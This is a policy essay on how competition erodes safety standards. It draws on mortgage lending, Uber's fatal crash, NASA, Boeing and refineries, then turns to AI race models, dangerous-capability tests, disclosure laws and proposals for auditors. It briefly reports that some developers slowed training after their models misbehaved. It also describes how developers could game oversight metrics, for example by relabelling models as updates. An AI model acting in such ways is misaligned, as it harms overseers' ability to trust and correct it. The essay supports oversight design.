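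### Mortgages before the financial crisis

A mortgage lender's standard is how carefully it checks that borrowers can repay. Subprime mortgages go to people with weak credit histories or large debts relative to their income. American subprime lending almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, to $600 billion a year. Defaults then rose, and by August 2007 the losses were disrupting credit markets around the world.

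*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used more than 50 million mortgage applications to study whether competition had made lenders less careful. Where new lenders won a larger share of applications, existing subprime lenders rejected fewer of theirs. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of competitors, a typical difference between places or years, also went with a fall of three percentage points in the subprime rejection rate. The new lenders could borrow slightly more cheaply, which may have forced local lenders to take more risks to keep their customers.

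These results allow for differences in house prices, incomes and how often lenders sold their loans to investors. But the researchers had no data on borrowers' credit scores. In the mortgage market as a whole, existing lenders rejected more applications when new lenders arrived.

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also put less emphasis on competition as they revised the study. Their February 2008 draft described the arrival of large new lenders as "triggering declines in lending standards", and the 2009 version said it "contributed". The summary of the version published in 2012 attributes the decline mainly to growing demand for loans and doesn't mention new lenders. The study fits the evidence from car inspections, where new competitors also made existing firms more lenient, but it is a weaker test because lenders chose which places to enter.

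The first draft appeared in December 2007, too late to warn anyone. Regulators had earlier signs from their own surveys. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked its examiners each year whether banks had changed their standards. The *2007 Survey of Credit Underwriting Practices* (2007) gives these results for home loans:

| Year | Banks that eased standards | Banks that tightened them |
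|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14% | 9% |
| 2001 | 12% | 16% |
| 2003 | 2% | 12% |
| 2004 | 7% | 7% |
| 2005 | 22% | 5% |
| 2006 | 26% | 5% |
| 2007 | 19% | 14% |

The figures changed clearly in 2005, about two years before the crisis. An alarm set to go off whenever more than 10% of banks eased their standards would have caught the change, but it would also have gone off in 1999 and 2001. A 20% threshold would have caught the change without those two earlier alarms, but nobody in 2004 could have known that 20% would work.

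The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also surveyed banks every quarter and had asked consistent questions since the early 1990s, according to *Real Consequences of Bank Mortgage Lending Standards* (2016). Yet *The July 2006 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2006) gave little sign of trouble. The share of banks that had eased mortgage standards in the past three months was only about ten percentage points larger than the share that had tightened them. The Federal Reserve was mostly surveying the wrong lenders. Of the 30 banks that held any subprime mortgages, almost three-quarters said these made up less than 5% of their home loans.

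The survey also measured changes instead of levels. In its *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2005), the Federal Reserve told banks to report their business-lending policies as unchanged if the policies had stayed the same for three months, even if they were loose by longer-term norms. Under such a rule, a bank that lowered its standards in early 2004 and kept them low would report "unchanged" for the next three years. A watchlist for AI companies could have the same flaw if it recorded only whether each release had less testing than the last.

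By spring 2007, more than half of the 16 subprime lenders in the Federal Reserve's survey said they had recently tightened their standards (Inman, 2007). New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, had already gone bankrupt. Someone tracking only whether standards were tightening or loosening would have seen an improvement just as the harm was appearing.

### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, the leader in self-driving cars. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, had said that a rival that developed the technology first could put Uber out of business.

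The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the human driver to step in, but the driver was looking at her phone.

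In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The safety board found that Uber could have used its cameras to check whether the remaining operator was paying attention, but rarely did, and that its self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The board blamed the operator for the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It didn't establish that Uber had removed the second person because of competition.

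Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the division, told executives in an email that the division's cars were having accidents far too often, and recommended putting two people back in each car. The public learned of the email in December 2018, the same month Uber resumed testing on public roads, with two people in each car.

Accident counts alone would have been a poor warning. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes while driving themselves, but in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. Uber's removal of the second operator was a better sign, because it took away a safeguard without evidence that the safeguard was no longer needed.

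### Who knew, and who could act

| Harm | Sign | Time before the harm | Who knew | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January 1986 | A joint opened in a test, 1977 | More than 8 years | Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall | NASA's managers |
| Challenger | The launch constraint, July 1985 | 6 months | Booster managers at Marshall | The same managers, and senior officials who apparently hadn't heard of it |
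| Columbia, February 2003 | Foam came off the same spot, October 2002 | Less than 4 months | Shuttle engineers and managers | The same managers |
| 737 MAX, October 2018 | Engineers' questions about MCAS, June 2016 | 28 months | Some Boeing engineers | Boeing's managers and the FAA |
| 737 MAX | The survey on undue pressure, November 2016 | 23 months | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA |
| Mortgage crisis, August 2007 | A jump in banks easing standards, 2005 | About 2 years | Regulators | Lenders and regulators |
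| Uber, March 2018 | One operator per car instead of two, autumn 2017 | About 5 months | Uber | Uber and Arizona |
| Uber | Miller's email, 13 March 2018 | 5 days | Miller and Uber's executives | Uber's executives |

At NASA and Boeing, the people who understood the problem best usually couldn't stop the work. Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After a cold flight in January 1985 badly damaged several O-rings, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made leaks more likely. By the time an 18-page analysis reached NASA's most senior review, it had shrunk to a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

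The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it in writing. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The Commission also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the meeting between Marshall and Thiokol the night before the launch.

Lack of information doesn't explain every failure to act, though. In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a briefing on the O-rings that the commission considered detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The briefing also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In 1994, Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban abusive mortgage terms at any lender, including those it didn't supervise, but the Fed didn't use this power to restrict subprime lending broadly until July 2008.

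### How often the same signs came to nothing

All of these cases are included because they ended badly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how events turned out overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The House committee investigating the 737 MAX received about 600,000 pages of records. An investigator with that many pages of a company's records will almost certainly find somebody who was worried. Successful projects have worried staff too, but they don't lead to inquiries.

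Studying only disasters repeats the mistake NASA's managers made before the Challenger launch, when they looked at temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and missed the link between cold and damage. A sign's likelihood ratio compares how often the sign appears before disasters with how often it appears when nothing goes wrong, so calculating it requires both kinds of cases.

NASA recovered the boosters from 23 Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, and 14 of those flights had burned or heated O-rings in the joints between segments or at the nozzle. All 14 returned safely, so by this rough count, anyone who had predicted a disaster after each damaged flight would have been wrong 14 times in a row. Foam loss is an even worse predictor, because if it happened on every flight, it couldn't be used to tell dangerous flights from safe ones.

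But these signs showed that the design wasn't working as its engineers had intended. The 14 safe flights with damaged rings were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each had carried a 19% chance of disaster, there would be about a 5% chance that all 14 would be safe. NASA's managers had good evidence that the damage didn't usually destroy the Shuttle, but almost no evidence that the risk was low enough to accept.

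In the survey of national banks, examiners reported in 2006 that 35% of banks had eased their standards for indirect consumer loans, which people typically get through a car dealer or shop, and that 13% had tightened them. The net easing was about the same as for home loans, yet the consumer loans didn't cause a comparable crisis. The harm depended on much more than how far standards had fallen, including how much money was at stake and what would happen if house prices dropped.

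So these signs were better evidence of falling standards than of coming disasters. If an AI developer cuts its testing five times without an accident, that doesn't show the cuts were safe. An observer who reported them raised false alarms only if the cuts were adaptation.

### What refineries learned to count

The oil industry has tried to solve the hindsight problem by counting small failures whether or not they lead to a disaster. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

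BP had been tracking the refinery's injury rate, which in 2004 was the lowest on record. But that rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because it mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, which have different causes. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the vent system involved in the 2005 disaster had also released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two of these had caused fires, but none had led to a comparable disaster.

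At the board's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, published a standard set of process-safety indicators in 2010, divided into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 counts occasions when a safety system had to act or a plant went outside its safe limits. Tier 4 measures whether staff do what keeps a plant safe, such as finishing inspections on time. The higher-numbered tiers should give earlier warning, and they provide far more events to learn from.

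Serious leaks are too rare to reveal much about a single plant's safety. Suppose a refinery averages two a year. Even if its safety never changes, about one year in seven will have no serious leaks, and about one in seven will have four or more. Its managers could easily mistake this chance variation for a real change in safety.

Tiers 3 and 4 produce larger numbers, but it is harder to show that they predict major accidents, because a plant can be late with its inspections for years without an explosion. In a 2016 review, Paul Swuste and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet" among process-safety indicators. A plant whose staff report problems may also look more dangerous than it is, like an AI company that publishes its failures.

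This evidence offers little hope of predicting an AI disaster from a few numbers. The refineries' method is still worth copying, because it records the times when nothing went wrong. AI developers could log every model they release after it fails a safety test, every test they cut short, and every time one safeguard fails and another catches the problem. A company that makes only a few major releases a year would take a long time to learn much from its own log, so developers would need to use the same definitions and combine their records.

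## Would a warning be believed and acted on?

Most of the warnings at NASA, Boeing and Uber went from staff to their own managers. A warning about an AI race must also persuade a developer's rivals, or a government that can restrain them all, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Rivals and governments are harder to convince, since they have reasons to doubt a company that says danger is close.

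### Why a rival may not believe it

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two competing labs. Each lab has a warning system, such as a set of danger tests, whose results only it can see. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The labs can demand too much evidence before acting because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 1 unit and prevents a disaster that would cost it 10. If both labs act together, the project is worthwhile for each once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. But a lab that acts alone also loses ground worth 3 units, so it waits until the chance exceeds 40%. If both warning systems put the chance at 25%, the labs should act together, but neither will act alone.

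The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a situation persists after the conditions that produced it have changed. In the example, the evidence could rise from 5% to 35% without changing what either lab does, because each still expects to act alone.

Sharing evidence may not make a warning credible, because a lab that wants its rival to act can show it only the most alarming results. Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests, each of which gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. The rival initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. If the labs had agreed on a single test beforehand and it gave an alarming result, the rival should raise its estimate to 60%. But if the lab chose which result to show, the rival should raise its estimate only to about 22%, because a harmless model has an 88% chance of producing at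 least one alarming result in 20 tests.

A rival can have good reason to doubt a lab's warning even if the danger is real. In the model, a warning is therefore most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. For example, a rival with an equally capable AI system could rerun the lab's test on that system.

A developer with a large lead will probably find a new danger first, when no rival yet has a model on which to check the finding. By the time a rival can check, the lead may have narrowed enough that the two compete harder. An outside tester with access to both companies could verify the evidence earlier, if both companies trusted the tester.

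### When a believed warning speeds up the race

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. Rivals also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

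*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which a rival fully believes a warning and speeds up because of it. In the model, a lab finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves, but it also tells the rival that the lab may be ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. Labs with a valuable lead lose most if the rival speeds up, so they withhold such evidence more often.

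Ding works through an example with two levels of reward for reporting:

| | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that publish a dangerous finding | 18% | 33% |
| Other labs that publish one | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The larger reward produces more warnings but makes an accident more likely, because the rival's extra speed adds more risk than the warnings remove. A government that judged its policy by the number of published warnings would wrongly think it was working. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a lab that shares in the harm from an accident would not issue a warning that made one more likely.

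Giving labs a confidential way to alert defenders works much better. With the smaller reward, 61% of public warnings make the rival speed up, and adding this option cuts that share to about 8%. It also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. But the public can't see confidential warnings, so Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold a complete log of test results.

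These figures come from assumed costs and rewards, so they don't measure how often real rivals respond this way. Ding notes that public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can prompt a response. OpenAI said it began work on a famous mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

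A limited disaster may not frighten everyone into cooperating, though some people expect it to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a "warning shot" would do little unless it also changed what the competitors stood to gain, for instance by leading governments to impose liability. It could even speed up the race if each competitor thought its own AI was safer than its rival's, because a greater danger would then make it more important to win. This prediction depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after their models misbehaved, so incidents can change what companies do, at least for a while.

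### Danger tests that fall behind

A warning also depends on tests that can detect the danger. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how well a set of tests tracks a growing danger. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, from mild to severe, and estimate the danger as the highest level that any test detects. This estimate is a minimum, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

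How far it falls short depends on the tests' sensitivity, r. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a danger threshold is

1 − e^(−r × distance past the threshold).

If a model is one level past the threshold, the tests have an 86% chance of showing that it has crossed when their sensitivity is 2, but a 39% chance when it is 0.5. The same drop in sensitivity widens the average gap between the estimated and true danger from about half a level to about two levels.

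If nobody builds tests for higher levels, the gap between a model's estimated and actual level grows without limit as models improve. If the hardest test detects level 5, the estimate stays at 5 or below even when a model reaches level 8. METR ran into a version of this problem when its hardest software tasks proved too easy for Claude Mythos 5.

Bova and colleagues identify two ways competition can cause such failures. Companies may not build up the resources for good tests, or they may have good tests and not act on the results. The first is easy to overlook. A new test for a danger that no model yet poses is expensive and attracts no customers, so a company under pressure can postpone it without breaking any rule. As competition intensifies, the company's tests become less informative, and people may mistake a drop in alarms for a sign of safety.

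One recommendation is to divide investment between tests for dangers close to the currently estimated level and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, while the second limits how far a model can advance before anyone notices. A watchlist could record when developers last added a harder test, as well as the results of existing tests.

### How publishing a sign can spoil it

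If a bad reading on a watchlist has consequences, companies have a reason to improve the reading without improving safety. This is Goodhart's law, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as people optimising for a metric that has become a target instead of for the result it was meant to measure. A developer that must report how many days it spent testing could start the count early, with only two staff testing. If the rule covers only new models, the developer could call its next model an update.

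Secret or random checks make this harder. If inspectors fully examined one release in four, chosen at random, a developer that cut its testing every time would have a 68% chance of being inspected at least once in four releases. The checks still need inspectors who can recognise a shortened test and regulators who punish it. In Chile, weekly surprise visits did not stop car inspection stations from becoming more lenient. Paperwork helps a developer less if the regulator checks results instead, for example with the trial of planted flaws described earlier.

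Announcing a race can also help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could encourage developers to cut corners and make cooperation harder. In Askell and colleagues' example, caution is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If a false report of a race lowers each developer's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 45%, both have reason to cut safety. If they do, the report becomes true, and whoever wrote it appears to have been right.

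It is generally better to report exactly what happened than to keep quiet, because silence would protect developers that really are cutting safety. "Two developers gave outside testers half as long as last year" does much less to suggest to rivals that a race is inevitable than "the race is out of control". The specific statement is also easier to check and correct.

### What companies must already report

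Governments have begun to require some of the information that a watchlist would use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe American state laws. Zhu explains what California and the European Union require when a company changes its framework.

| Rule | What large developers must supply | Deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
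| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a justification for any material change, and reports of critical safety incidents | 30 days for changes, 15 days for incidents | The justification need not list every change |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents | 72 hours for incidents | An incident report comes after something has gone wrong |
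| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar information, plus an independent audit | Audits every year from 2028 | No compulsory audits for more than a year |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A framework, with a changelog saying how and why each update changed it | A review at least every 12 months, and updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | The changelog can describe changes in general terms |

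These rules will reveal more about a developer's documents and accidents than about its everyday safety work. A developer could publish its framework on time, report every incident and still halve the time it spends testing. Illinois's audits could catch this, but only if auditors compare each year's testing with the previous year's.

California's law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so its duties for individual models may not cover most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

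Zhu proposes that the rules on revisions require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A justification explains why a company changed its framework, but readers may still have to find the changes themselves. Zhu found that companies omitted much of what they had changed from their accounts. The problem was no smaller after SB 53 took effect, although there were too few revisions to judge the law's impact.

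A redline, which marks every edit, would meet this duty automatically. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two. But an important change can be hard to find in a redline with hundreds of trivial ones, and the markup doesn't show whether an edit strengthened or weakened a commitment. A list of changes with a redline attached would be more useful than either alone.

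Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers outside the company can't check the list. The EU's AI Office receives each update from the companies that signed the code, so it could compare the versions now, without a new law.

### Plans to slow down together

Better information has limited use if every company still expects to act alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan to slow the development of advanced AI. Under the plan, leading companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic now does this with METR, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from the United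 States and other democratic governments.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the leading American developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

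OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

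An AI standards body funded by the industry would face the same risk as credit rating agencies, whose customers want good ratings. FINRA reduces this risk because most brokers must belong to it to do business with the public, and it can fine or expel them. The AI body would be much weaker if a company could leave after failing a test.

#### The antitrust obstacle

Agreements among competitors can also break antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that cooperate to raise prices or limit supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists useful kinds of cooperation, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Regulators might object that the companies were restricting output, dividing up the market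 or exchanging commercially sensitive information.

Fear of a lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating on safety even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which safety agreements the law allows. Felstead suggests that regulators issue this guidance, or that Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects some joint research.

How much antitrust law matters here depends on what the companies want to do. Sharing a method for detecting biological risks is probably much easier to defend than agreeing to delay products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an agreement for sharing safety information among its members, though it has published few details. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and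 Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

Companies can slow down in two ways that avoid much of the problem. First, a company can decide to slow down on its own, without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can sometimes restrain themselves this way if they see each other's capabilities quickly enough. Second, a government can set the limit, so that companies are obeying a law instead of making a deal among themselves.

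#### Rivalry with China

An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Amodei responds that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could greatly improve safety. That is more plausible when the lead is long. If Chinese models are only months behind, a 90-day delay could use up much of the lead, and repeated delays could use up all of it. Bessent's argument is strongest against a long pause by one country. It gives little reason to oppose a few weeks of independent testing, or better protection against theft, which would help keep a lead.

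### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which happens when rules serve the companies they are meant to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that these developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business.

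The worry is reasonable, because even well-meant rules can favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but only 0.01% if it were $50 billion. Standards written by three companies could also require the kinds of tests those three already run.

But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, as the case of the arms manager H. H. Mulliner showed. Some people who warn about AI also have little to gain from rules that protect the leading companies. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, and Bilal Chughtai, who repeated Coxon's concerns, had left Google DeepMind.

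How a rule is designed can address part of the charge. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it exempts small companies. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside Anthropic and could delay its own models. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and says "the dispute is over who writes them". Letting an independent body write the standards, with input from smaller companies and outside experts, would address that objection better than asking the largest developers to prove their motives are pure.

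Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects instead that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science", and Trump has called such warnings "hoaxes". A fairer standards body won't persuade people who doubt that the danger exists, but evidence that they or someone they trust can check might persuade them.

### What would make a sign lead to action

The Trump administration has created one body that could receive such evidence, a task force that adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

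*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the task force and the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

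The dates will make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Gan notes that the accord also sets no penalties. The task force therefore has no way under the accord to compel a company to act.

The auditors could provide the verification a watchlist needs if they can see the original records. A developer's statement that testing lasted four weeks is much less useful than access logs showing when testers received the final model and what they could do with it. A company that chooses its own auditor can also replace one it finds too strict. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that every company contributes to.

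The threshold for a response has to be set before anyone sees the result. Otherwise a company can explain away any shortfall, and a critic can treat any shortfall as proof of a race. A watchlist entry might require developers to give outside testers at least 15 working days with the final version of any major new model. After a first shortfall, the developer would have to explain it publicly within ten days. After a second within a year, the developer would have to delay the release until the testers had their full time. The entry would also need to define a major model by its capabilities, so that a developer couldn't avoid the requirement by calling a new model an update.

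Someone must then have the power to impose that delay. California can fine a developer $1 million, but that is too little to deter a company that earns far more each day. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Amodei's proposed law would let the American government stop risky training before there is a model to recall, but Congress has not passed it.

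Even that power can fail if the person who holds it is free to make exceptions. NASA had a formal hold on Shuttle launches, but the manager in charge of it waived it for six launches in a row. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should decide on any exception to an AI safety threshold and publish the reasons each time, so that outsiders could see when exceptions were becoming routine.
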